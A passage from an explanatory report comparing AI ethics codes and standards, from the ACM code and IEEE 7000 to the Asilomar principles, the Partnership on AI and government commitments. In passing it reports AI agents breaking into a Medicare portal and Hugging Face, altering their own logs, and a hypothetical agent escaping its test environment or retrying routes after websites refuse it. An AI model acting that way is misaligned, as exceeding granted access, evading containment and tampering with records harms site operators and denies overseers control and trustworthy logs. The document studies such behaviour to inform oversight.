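Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, thinks AI lacks the norms that would make such arrangements work. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compares the field to a "late-stage teenager" that has discovered its powers before learning restraint. He mainly contrasts AI with CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Leading biologists agreed to a moratorium on using it to edit human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, colleagues shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and journals would not publish him. Reich says almost nobody can name an AI scientist whose model led to similar treatment.

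The CRISPR case suggests that a profession can punish people without a licensing system if its members care enough. But the Chinese government also imprisoned the researcher, so it is hard to say how much scientists' disapproval would have achieved alone. Shunning would probably work less well in frontier AI, where researchers can build a career inside a company that doesn't need to publish in journals. Reich wants outside auditors and review boards as well as professional norms, and he doesn't believe the AI field can adopt medical norms wholesale.

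One objection to treating AI like medicine is that a doctor usually has a single patient whose interests come first. An AI developer has an employer, the employer's customers and those customers' users, and the harm may fall on someone else, as it did in Australia. Structural engineering is a better comparison, because a property company pays the engineer, who is still responsible for the safety of everyone who enters the building. ACM's task force took a similar approach by making the public good paramount when principles conflict. Some commenters called "the public good" too vague to mean anything, but the task force could not find a better phrase for a global audience.

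Deciding who needs a licence would also be difficult. Surgery is generally easy to recognise, but AI development can include a student adapting a free model on a home computer. ACM's definition of its audience includes students and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", which is far too broad for a licensing law. A workable scheme might cover only the people who approve the release of frontier models, much as a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. A regulator could keep track of these people, since only a dozen or so companies are involved. But licences are national, so companies might move the approval to a country with an easier exam unless governments coordinated.

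Licensing could partly solve the lack of common training, since an exam would give universities something to teach towards. Deciding what to put in the exam would be harder. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has pointed out that AI lacks medicine's proven methods for turning principles into practice, and nobody yet has a reliable method for making a frontier model safe. An exam could still cover known precautions, such as restricting an agent's internet access during tests and keeping records that the agent can't edit. That standard would be low, but it seems worth having after agents broke into Hugging Face and altered their own logs.

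### An engineer told to release something unsafe

Suppose an ACM member at an AI company has tested an agent 200 times, and it escaped its restricted environment in three of the tests. Nobody knows why, and her manager wants to release the agent on Friday. If the tests are representative and customers run the agent 10,000 times a day, it would escape about 150 times a day.

The Code requires her to report the problem to people who can act on it. Her ethical judgement is the "final guide" on whether to keep working on the release, so she can refuse. If company policy conflicts with either step, she should consider challenging it through internal channels before breaking it. If the leaders ignore the danger, whistle-blowing may be necessary. Her duty of confidentiality has an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the Code, but she may disclose that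 evidence only to "appropriate authorities". Sending the test results to a safety regulator could qualify, but posting them on social media almost certainly would not.

This gives her some support in an argument with her manager, because she can say that she is following her profession's published standards, which are harder to dismiss than a personal worry. If the manager is also a member, he has a duty to support policies that reflect the Code. Gotterbarn told Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the Code says "a thousand times" that staff should refuse to help with something bad for society.

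The company can still fire her. Retaliating against someone who reports a violation in good faith is inconsistent with the Code, but ACM can discipline only its members, and it can't give her back her job or pay her legal bills. The exception to confidentiality may not protect her from a lawsuit either, because a court would look at her employment contract and the whistle-blower law where she works. She would be wise to see a lawyer before sending the test results to anyone outside the company.

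## The IEEE's attempt to turn ethics into engineering standards

ACM's code does not specify how many failed tests must stop a release. Engineers usually get such limits from technical standards. UNESCO asked for testable standards on safety and transparency but left others to write them. The IEEE, a professional association for engineers with over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries, had already started writing standards of this kind. It is better placed than most to do this because its standards arm maintains more than 1,900 standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi.

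### Three versions of Ethically Aligned Design

In 2016 the IEEE brought volunteers together in a Global Initiative on the ethics of AI, whose main product is a long document called *Ethically Aligned Design*. Winfield (2016), who co-chaired the committee on general principles, recalls a "very demanding timetable" of phone meetings, with one gathering in The Hague that August. The first version of the document came out in December.

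| Version | Contributors | General principles | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, December 2016 | Over 100 experts | Four | A full chapter |
| Version 2, December 2017 | Over 250 experts | Five | Still covered, in warier language |
| First edition, 2019 | Over 1,000 experts | Eight | No chapter |

Version 1 of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) states that it "is not a code of conduct or a professional code of ethics". Engineers already had those, and version 1 offers only "candidate recommendations". The first edition (2019) calls its principles "imperatives" and uses "shall" in most of them. That looks much more like an ethical code, although nobody has to sign it and nobody loses anything by ignoring it.

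Under the eight principles, people who make AI should respect human rights, treat human well-being as a main measure of success and give individuals control over their data. They should show evidence that a system works, make the basis of its decisions discoverable, guard against misuse and specify what skills its operators need. A hospital could use several of these principles to question a supplier. The accountability principle is too strict because it requires "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". Nobody can give one for everything a large language model writes, so a developer who took the principle literally could never release a chatbot.

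The drafters admitted in 2016 that most of them came from North America and Europe, and they asked for comments. They received over 200 pages of comments on version 1 and over 300 on version 2, and the IEEE Global Initiative published the second batch unedited. Researchers in Japan held a workshop on version 1, and *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee, 2017) collects the participants' views. Arisa Ema, one of the organisers, later helped with the initiative's global coordination. By version 2, the initiative had new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil.

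The effects are clearest in the philosophy. Version 1 opened with only Aristotle's idea of human flourishing. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Executive Summary* of version 2 added Shinto, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics, and the 2019 edition added the school of Mo, ancient Chinese rivals of the Confucians. At least one recommendation also changed. In 2016 the drafters wanted a method for translating legal duties into technical terms, and by 2019 the method also had to allow for "diverse cultural norms".

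The approach to personal data changed much less. In version 1, the drafters conceded that their emphasis on the individual reflected "largely Western views" and might neglect information as a communal resource. Three years later, individual control over data had become one of the eight general principles. Outside comments seem to have widened the range of traditions the drafters cited more than they changed their aims.

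### The missing chapter on highly capable AI

Version 1 had a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). Much of its advice fits the incidents of 2026. It advised developers to build secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems and to make systems "corrigible", so that they accept shutdown and modification by their operators. It also advised them to set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance what would trigger a special review, such as a system that far exceeds expectations, rapidly improves itself or resists correction.

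The most demanding recommendation was that potentially dangerous systems should be "safe by design". The drafters did not count a system as safe by design if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but can't because its developers have restricted what it can do. Restrictions, monitors and tripwires should be there in case the design fails. On this view, an agent that behaves well only because someone has cut off its internet access is badly designed, even if the block has always held.

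They also warned that safety is hard to add later, and compared AI with the programming language C. To save memory, C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This left programs open to a kind of attack that was still among the most common when the drafters wrote.

In version 2, the drafters added "Alleged" before "Artificial General Intelligence" in the heading and "according to some theories" before the warning that such systems would become harder to correct. In 2019 they left the chapter out, along with chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons". The IEEE might still publish all three once it had accepted them.

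Timing may fully explain the omission, since the review before publication considered whether each chapter was mature enough. But the review also considered the IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might work later, and it is hard to be neutral about superintelligence or killer robots. UNESCO's experts also dropped their wording on catastrophic harms between drafts the following year.

A little of the substance remained. Under the 2019 principle on human rights, AI should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control", and the IEEE had started a standards project on fail-safe design.

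### From a value to a line in the design

The volunteers also wanted to supply ideas for formal standards, and by 2019 their work had inspired fourteen projects. The central one, IEEE 7000, took five years. The IEEE approved it in June 2021 and launched it that September. In the launch announcement, IEEE (2021) recommended that organisations use the standard when they design systems.

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, so it governs how a team works and doesn't specify what the product must be like. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the method behind it, which combines innovation management, risk management and software engineering. The team gathers the people the system will affect, asks what they value, ranks the values, turns them into requirements and records how each requirement shapes the design. The earlier *Value-based Engineering for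 Ethics by Design* (2020) illustrates the steps with a telemedicine start-up, one of four case studies, and recommends using ethical theories to identify values that people might not think of.

A hypothetical company is building an AI agent to submit forms, such as visa applications and benefit claims, on government websites. It invites applicants (including some who are blind), the clerks who process the forms, and security staff from two of the agencies whose sites the agent will visit.

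The applicants want privacy, and they want speed, because a late form can cost them a month's benefit. The clerks want accuracy, since they have to correct the mistakes. The security staff want the agent to respect access limits by giving up when a site refuses a request. Ethical theory might have produced the same value without the security staff, by asking what would happen if every company's agent tried to get around refusals. Government websites would be under constant attack.

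The managers then rank the values with the group. They put access limits first and speed last, because a late form hurts one applicant and a break-in could expose thousands.

Next come what the IEEE (2021) calls "value dispositions", which are roughly the features of a system that help or hinder a value. The agent's habit of trying again after a failure hinders respect for access limits. So the team writes a requirement: *After a website refuses a request, the agent shall send no further request to that organisation until a named person approves it.*

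The engineers could simply put this sentence in the agent's instructions, but the model might ignore it. They decide to route all its traffic through a gateway that the model can't alter and that closes after a refusal. The finished record might look like this:

| Value | Requirement | Design | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | No request after a refusal without approval | Gateway outside the model's control | 10,000 simulated refusals, and no further request gets out |
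| Accuracy | The applicant confirms every figure | The submit button stays locked until then | Check 1,000 submissions for a confirmation |
| Privacy | Uploaded documents disappear within 24 hours | Automatic deletion | Search the storage for older files |

An auditor can trace a value to the test logs, or start from the gateway and ask why it is there. If an engineer later wants to remove the gateway because it slows the agent down, the record shows which value its removal would undermine.

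If none of 10,000 simulated refusals leads to another request, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if the agent meets 10,000 refusals a day in real use, that still allows up to three unauthorised requests a day. With a million simulated refusals and no failures, the limit falls to about one a month. These figures hold only if the simulated websites behave like real ones.

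Such a gateway could have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal case. But that agent's task was research, not submitting forms, so its team could have followed IEEE 7000 without thinking to invite an Australian agency to take part.

### Sister standards and certificates

The other projects in the series cover more specific subjects, including transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias, children's data, nudging and well-being. The most relevant to safety are probably IEEE P7009, on fail-safe design, and IEEE P7001, on transparency, which matters because investigators need to find out what an autonomous system did before an accident.

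The IEEE also runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. The IEEE describes four phases for certifying a product: the assessor and the company agree on the scope, identify the system's ethical risks, and compare the system with the relevant criteria, and then the system receives a mark if it passes. Because the company has to agree to the scope, it has some say in what the assessor examines. ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* also describes a separate certificate for individuals.

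The four criteria are accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. Safety is not one of them, so an agent that keeps applicants' data private and treats applicants equally could do well on most of the assessment and still be willing to break into a portal. A good assessor might raise this under accountability. IEEE has since added short courses that apply the criteria to particular fields, technologies and laws.

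Uptake looks modest. Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* reports that the IEEE had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, a figure that AI CERTs, a training company, dates to late 2024. The number of assessors gives little indication of how many systems have passed.

The Joint Specification in that announcement is another way to assess AI systems, and it includes human oversight and technical safety. It would be more useful to companies as a harmonised standard, which would let them presume they comply with European Union law. AI CERTs notes that one of the official standards bodies must adopt it before it can have that status.

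The IEEE's main additions in 2025 and 2026 concern who assesses products. In April 2025 it chose a British organisation to certify products against its 2024 standard on checking users' ages online, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS partners with IEEE on certification program for 2089.1 age assurance standard*. In 2026 it has been licensing CertifAIEd assessors for $999 a year and running a registry of assessed products. The IEEE presents this as a way for companies to start before they seek full certification. A listed product may therefore not have earned the mark, so buyers will have to read the registry carefully.

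### Whether standards could become the global code

Supporters of this route can point out that standards already have the recognition that other codes lack. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, adopted IEEE 7000 through a fast-track procedure, according to their reissue of the text (IEEE, 2021). They published it in November 2022, about 17 months after the IEEE had approved it, without long negotiations between governments over amendments. The Millennium Project, a think tank, told the UN that the United States and China jointly lead the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so the two main AI powers already write standards together, and America's departure from UNESCO doesn't affect this work.

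A precise standard is also easy to apply. A ministry can copy the requirement on refusals into its purchasing terms, check an agent's logs against it and reject suppliers that don't meet it.

But the success of Wi-Fi is a misleading precedent. Manufacturers follow the Wi-Fi standard without being forced to, because a laptop that doesn't meet it won't connect. Ignoring the requirement on refusals, by contrast, gives a company an agent that finishes more jobs, which its customers may prefer. Ethical standards are more like fire safety standards for furniture, which manufacturers follow largely because laws, insurers and big buyers require them. An ethical standard for frontier AI would need similar pressure.

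Following the same process also doesn't guarantee the same outcome. Suppose a rival company follows all the same steps but consults only its paying customers, who rank speed first. It derives a requirement that the agent try five other routes before reporting a failure, then builds this, tests it and records everything perfectly. An assessor could object that the company left out obvious stakeholders, but the IEEE's summary refers to "selected stakeholders", and the company selects them. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, as ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) acknowledges. Two agents could therefore both come with certificates for following IEEE 7000 and behave in opposite ways.

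The obvious remedy is to standardise the requirement itself, but the standard may be out of date before it is finished. A project on AI agents that began today and took as long as IEEE 7000 would finish at the end of 2031. The IEEE has also been slow on language models. In June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, IEEE SA's *Communique of the IEEE Standards Association on Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2023) drew attention to the need for standards. The IEEE's renewed Global Initiative is still only "initiating an exploration" of a family of standards for such models, according to the IEEE. The Millennium Project, whose author was a voting member of an IEEE group on AI governance, complained that the standards under way covered only narrow AI.

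The renewed initiative has at least brought back "safety by design", the phrase from the chapter that went missing in 2019. But the IEEE warns that people often misunderstand "safety" when they apply it to systems that involve both technology and society.

These two objections conflict. IEEE 7000 mentions no particular technology, so its steps still work for an agent that nobody could have built in 2021. The requirement about refusals is far more useful today but might be irrelevant in three years. A sensible arrangement would be a stable process with a short list of compulsory tests that a smaller group could revise every few months.

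Choosing that group would be difficult. The IEEE's working groups on ethics are open to anyone, but meeting for two hours every fortnight for five years takes each member 260 hours, not counting any reading. A large company can pay several people to attend, which a charity with three staff probably can't do. Time zones are another obstacle, since a call at 4 p.m. in London is at 1 a.m. in Tokyo for much of the year. Company dominance does not seem to have been a serious problem for IEEE 7000, whose method owes a lot to academics in Vienna. It would be a bigger risk for tests of frontier agents, because many of the people who know enough to write the tests work for the companies that would have to pass them.

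## Codes written by researchers and companies: the Asilomar principles and the Partnership on AI

Two groups have written codes for AI without negotiation among governments, and both gave company staff a large role in drafting them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The Partnership on AI, which five technology companies founded in 2016, started with eight broad tenets and later wrote detailed guidance for developers.

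### A vote on every principle

The Future of Life Institute's staff read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed other people's proposals into a draft list. They surveyed the people coming to the conference and rewrote the list. At Asilomar, small groups went through it, added new principles and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one. Finally, everyone voted on every version. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

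Requiring 90% support is a high bar for a single principle, but support for the whole list could have been much lower. Suppose 100 people vote and each principle draws ten objections. That makes 230 objections, more than two per person, so it is possible that nobody accepts all 23 principles. If the objections were spread at random, about nine people would accept them all. Real objections tend to come from the same few people, so the share of participants who accepted the whole list was probably much higher than 9%.

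The voting rule also let the conference overrule a small minority. But FLI had chosen the guests, which probably did more than the rule to make agreement possible.

### Races, capability and self-improvement

Principle 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on avoiding races, states in one sentence that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Askell and colleagues analysed the problem of corner-cutting in a race two years later. The principle doesn't limit how fast a lab may go, and it doesn't specify which standards count or what a lab should do if its rivals refuse to cooperate.

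Under principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagree about them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but told FLI that this principle bothered him because it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy, compared AI safety with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case, and said that people who prepare for extremely capable AI lose little if they are wrong. The caution seems to have been good advice, since an AI agent has now broken into a government server while looking up statistics.

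Principle 22 requires developers to put "strict safety and control measures" on systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly make them better or more numerous. The word "designed" leaves a large gap, because it excludes systems that were built for another purpose but are used for self-improvement. A company could use a coding assistant to write most of the training software for its next model, then use that model to write the software for the one after, and still truthfully say that it had designed the assistant to help programmers.

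Under Principle 21, planning for catastrophic and existential risks must be in proportion to their expected impact. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, so even an unlikely disaster would justify an enormous effort. The principle gives no method for estimating such probabilities, and two honest labs could reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. Still, the Asilomar participants kept a clause on catastrophe, whereas UNESCO's experts dropped theirs in 2020.

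### What the signatories did next

FLI's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others as signatories of the principles, although the counter at the top of the page shows 5,720. The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021) also names Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers.

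Musk's conduct can be tested against principle 5 because he now runs an AI developer, xAI. In September 2026 he said he was overseeing the company's biggest expansion yet. Expanding doesn't itself breach the principle, since a lab can grow quickly and still cooperate on safety. xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024, but it is not on the Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners. The principle is too vague for anyone to judge whether this is enough cooperation.

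Nine years after the Asilomar principles, some of xAI's rivals have started on something closer to what principle 5 describes. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, which is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body that oversees brokers in the United States. Nolan (2026) reported two days later, in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, that technology leaders remain split over who should regulate advanced AI.

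FLI now calls for much stricter limits than principles 22 and 23. Principle 23 would allow the development of superintelligence if it served widely shared ideals and benefited all of humanity. In March 2023, FLI asked every lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2025, it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. That statement has about 106,000 signatures. FLI presumably no longer expects developers to adopt "strict" control measures voluntarily.

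Bill Hibbard had identified part of the problem in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. Principle 17 says that the people who control advanced AI should respect the processes that keep society healthy, but people disagree about what a healthy society is. Hibbard argued that without more transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret such phrases reasonably, and that people have often misplaced their trust in the past. An outsider could check whether a lab followed principle 5 only if the lab revealed its safety standards and when it had relaxed them.

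### The Partnership's tenets and how it makes decisions

Fortune (2016) reported that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft each had a representative on the Partnership's first board of ten. The companies said the group would research and recommend best practices and did not intend to lobby governments. Apple soon joined, and by 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them charities, civic organisations and human rights groups.

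Members "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. Most of these are promises to try. Members will seek to benefit as many people as possible, listen to the public, support open research and strive for a culture of trust among AI scientists. The firmest commitment is to oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Another is to ensure that AI research and technology "operates within secure constraints". OpenAI is a partner, and its agent was not operating within secure constraints when it broke into the Medicare portal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, because members promise only to try to uphold the tenets.

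The Partnership promises representation to the business community in one tenet but makes no such promise to civil society in any of them. Its bylaws, however, give companies and non-profit organisations equal numbers of board seats. The Partnership later opened the company seats to firms other than the founders and planned for a board of 18, as described in its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

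According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the board approves the overall strategy and every new member but does not decide the findings of particular projects. A small staff runs the projects with help from committees of invited partners and other experts. This arrangement should stop a director from Amazon, for example, from deleting an awkward recommendation, but it also means that Amazon has no duty to follow the recommendation.

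Companies also have a less visible influence on the Partnership through their funding. They supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025, and philanthropy supplied the rest, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Companies set no conditions on how their donations are spent, but a company that dislikes the results can stop giving.

### The 2023 guidance on releasing models

The Partnership's most detailed code is *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), for companies that train foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. Work formally began with a workshop in April 2023, and the first version came out on 24 October, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. People from more than 40 institutions took part. Of the working group's 15 named members, eight came from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind,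 IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, two from the Partnership's staff, and five from research and policy institutes.

A developer first picks one of three levels of capability: specialised models, such as music generators; advanced models, such as the chatbots of 2023; and "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models. If a model falls between two levels, the developer should choose the higher one. The developer then picks a type of release. The model may stay inside the company, be released as a research demonstration, run on a service that the company controls, or be open for anyone to download. These two choices determine which of 22 guidelines apply, and most of the guidelines include both minimum practices and more ambitious recommended ones. The developer should repeat the process after a major update, such as connecting a chatbot to live databases.

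| | Music generator that anyone can download | Frontier model on a controlled service |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that apply | 10 | All 22 |
| Tests before release | By the developer | By the developer and by outsiders |
| After release | Light monitoring, as a recommendation only | Continuous monitoring, incident reports and criteria for retiring the model |
| Effects on workers | Decent pay for people who label data | The same, plus disclosure of severe risks to the labour market |

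The list generally grows as models become more capable and more widely available. The Partnership recommended that developers restrict access to frontier models until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate, because they could not recall a model once someone had downloaded it.

Some of the practices are precise enough to check. For example, companies should pay data workers more than the local living wage, or use contractors that do. An auditor could check this by comparing the payroll with that wage. Other practices are much vaguer, such as "continuously monitor", which could mean every second or every month.

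The definition of the top level now works poorly. A model qualifies if it is significantly more advanced than the current state of the art. By that criterion, a company that only caught up with its strongest rival would avoid the top level, however dangerous both models were. Partnership on AI put GPT-4 in the middle level in 2023, when it was among the most capable models available. A model also qualifies if its released interfaces let it carry out actions in the real world, which today would include a cheap agent that makes restaurant reservations. The developer of such an agent could reasonably object to having to meet all 22 guidelines.

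The Medicare portal case exposes a more serious gap in the guidance. OpenAI's model was for internal use, so it belonged in the category with the least public availability, where the guidance is generally lighter. Lighter guidance makes sense if the danger is people misusing a model. It makes much less sense for an agent with internet access, because the danger then depends on how many computers the agent can reach, and it can reach just as many from inside the company. The guidance includes incident reporting, but among the duties that follow deployment.

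No company has to sign the guidance, and the Partnership warned readers not to treat it as the view of the contributors or their employers. These terms probably made it easier for competitors to write it together. The working group lists seven leading developers, but because of these terms, that isn't evidence that any of them agreed to follow the guidance.

### Why Access Now and Baidu left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter, it said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would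 never support one.

In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said some companies had made incremental changes, and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the organisations involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could do the most good.

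Lyons had a fair point about time, but her evidence was weak. Entering a contest doesn't show that a company changed its products, and nobody can check changes at companies she wouldn't name. The Partnership had opposed algorithms that assess defendants before trial, so it could take a firm position when it wanted to. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, which may explain the Partnership's silence on it.

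On the other hand, an organisation that includes both the sellers of a technology and the people who want to ban it is unlikely to agree on a ban. Access Now might have expected this. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards alongside them. The American Civil Liberties Union, which also campaigned against facial recognition, has remained a partner. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020 but are missing from the 2025 list.

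The Partnership also lost its only Chinese member that year. When the search company Baidu joined in 2018, Lyons said in the Partnership's announcement that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation". Baidu blamed its finances when it left. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cites an estimate that membership cost companies a few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so a fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of it. Experts suspected that tension between the United States and China was the real reason, although Baidu told the Partnership that it hoped to return in 2021, according to IndiaAI. Neither Baidu nor any other major Chinese AI developer was a partner in 2025.

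### The Partnership's work in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership has recently turned to AI agents and to checking what companies do. In September 2025 it published a framework for deciding when an agent needs a system that detects failures as they happen. A more recent report featured on its website found that the software used to build agents does not consistently produce the records companies need to monitor them, and a rule about investigating incidents is of little use without those records.

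In February 2026 the Partnership on AI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, presented two papers on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems, at a summit in Delhi (Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026)). In May the Partnership published a review of how well 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. Its researchers examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see, among other things, whether companies share usage data and report incidents (AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026)). The review is an outside check, but it covers only what companies have chosen to make public, so it could not have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI disclosed it.

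At its 2026 forum in Geneva, the Partnership announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a public tracker where organisations can share the steps they are taking (Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026)). In a press release carried by KBEW 98 Country, Finlay said that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof. She is right, but the tracker relies on organisations to describe their own progress, so its entries will be proof only if someone verifies them.

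### Fast drafting by a narrow group

Both groups worked quickly. FLI had its final list by the end of a conference, and the Partnership wrote 22 guidelines in about six months, whereas UNESCO took two years. Expertise also improved the texts. The Asilomar participants took self-improving AI seriously in 2017, and the Partnership's working group knew enough about how companies release models to treat models that people can download differently from those offered through a controlled service.

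FLI gave each participant an equal vote, but most of the people whom AI affects were not invited. Paula Boddington, an Oxford philosopher who was working on a code for AI researchers, thought medical ethics had benefited from citizens' groups "keeping a really close eye on it". She told Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, that the technology and academic worlds were both fairly homogeneous and that a code needed people with different politics and ways of thinking. The Partnership did include outside groups, but Access Now's experience suggests that taking part gave them little power over what companies did afterwards.

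The Partnership's membership is more useful for a code limited to frontier AI than its size suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all partners, so a rule that bound the members would cover a large share of the relevant work. Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers are not partners, although one of Anthropic's staff helped to write the 2023 guidance. If developers are racing each other, those absences alone could make the members reluctant to accept a burdensome rule.

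Private drafters lack authority, but they can gain some by getting governments to adopt their work. A California resolution of 2023 recites the Asilomar principles (ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023)), which gives them some official standing but does not make them more precise. The Partnership helped shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which seems a more promising route because that code is tied to a binding law.

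## Codes agreed among governments and leading AI companies

Since 2019, governments have also agreed texts on AI with one another and, more recently, with the companies that build it. The early texts contain general principles for all AI. Most of the later ones deal with frontier AI, and some ask its developers to share incident reports, to decide in advance what would make them stop, and to let outsiders test their models.

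### Principles for every kind of AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, before UNESCO had begun drafting its own. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings over about five months. All 36 OECD members and six other countries signed up, and by May 2024 the recommendation had 47 adherents, including the European Union.

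The OECD text has five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust and safe. The people who build or run it should be accountable for how it works. Five further recommendations, addressed to governments, cover matters such as research funding and retraining workers. None of this is binding. The OECD collects its members' AI policies in a public database and periodically reports on them, but this only shows whether a country has a policy, not whether anyone's AI is safe.

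A month later the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles taken almost word for word from the OECD's, although China and Russia had no vote on the OECD text. This supports premise 3, that agreement is possible, but only for statements so general that no government had to change what it was doing.

The OECD revised its text in May 2024. The most important addition for safety is that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The G20 had endorsed the 2019 wording, so China and Russia haven't accepted the override clause through that endorsement.

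### Eleven actions for developers

After ChatGPT appeared, the G7 group of rich democracies started talks on advanced AI under Japan's presidency. The talks became known as the Hiroshima process and led to a code of conduct on 30 October 2023. Officials from the seven governments and the European Union drafted it, and they addressed it directly to organisations that develop advanced AI. Those organisations should:

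1. find, test for and reduce risks before and throughout deployment
2. look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release
3. publish what each system can and can't do
4. share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers
5. publish their policies for managing risk
6. protect their models against theft, including by insiders
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
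8. give priority to research on safety
9. give priority to AI that helps with global problems such as climate change and disease
10. help to develop technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action includes testing by independent outsiders. It also covers the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, whether or not the developer designed them to, which makes it broader than the Asilomar principle on self-improving systems. But the fourth action has no deadline, and none of the eleven specifies when a company should stop.

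Companies did not sign the Hiroshima code. After a trial with 20 organisations in ten countries, the OECD opened a questionnaire in February 2025 that lets companies report how they apply it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 13 companies that first promised to take part. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them, but asking every company the same questions makes evasion easier to spot. For example, a reader can compare two companies' answers on incident reporting and notice that one is mostly about something else.

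### From Bletchley to Seoul

Two days after the G7 published its code, Britain brought together 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Both the United States and China signed the resulting declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. The declaration, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, says frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The governments only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, in a way that suits the context, and no one checks whether they are.

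The British and South Korean governments announced the much more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

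The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. They also agreed to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging the risks. Checking was left to anyone who chose to read the frameworks, and the companies' record since has been mixed.

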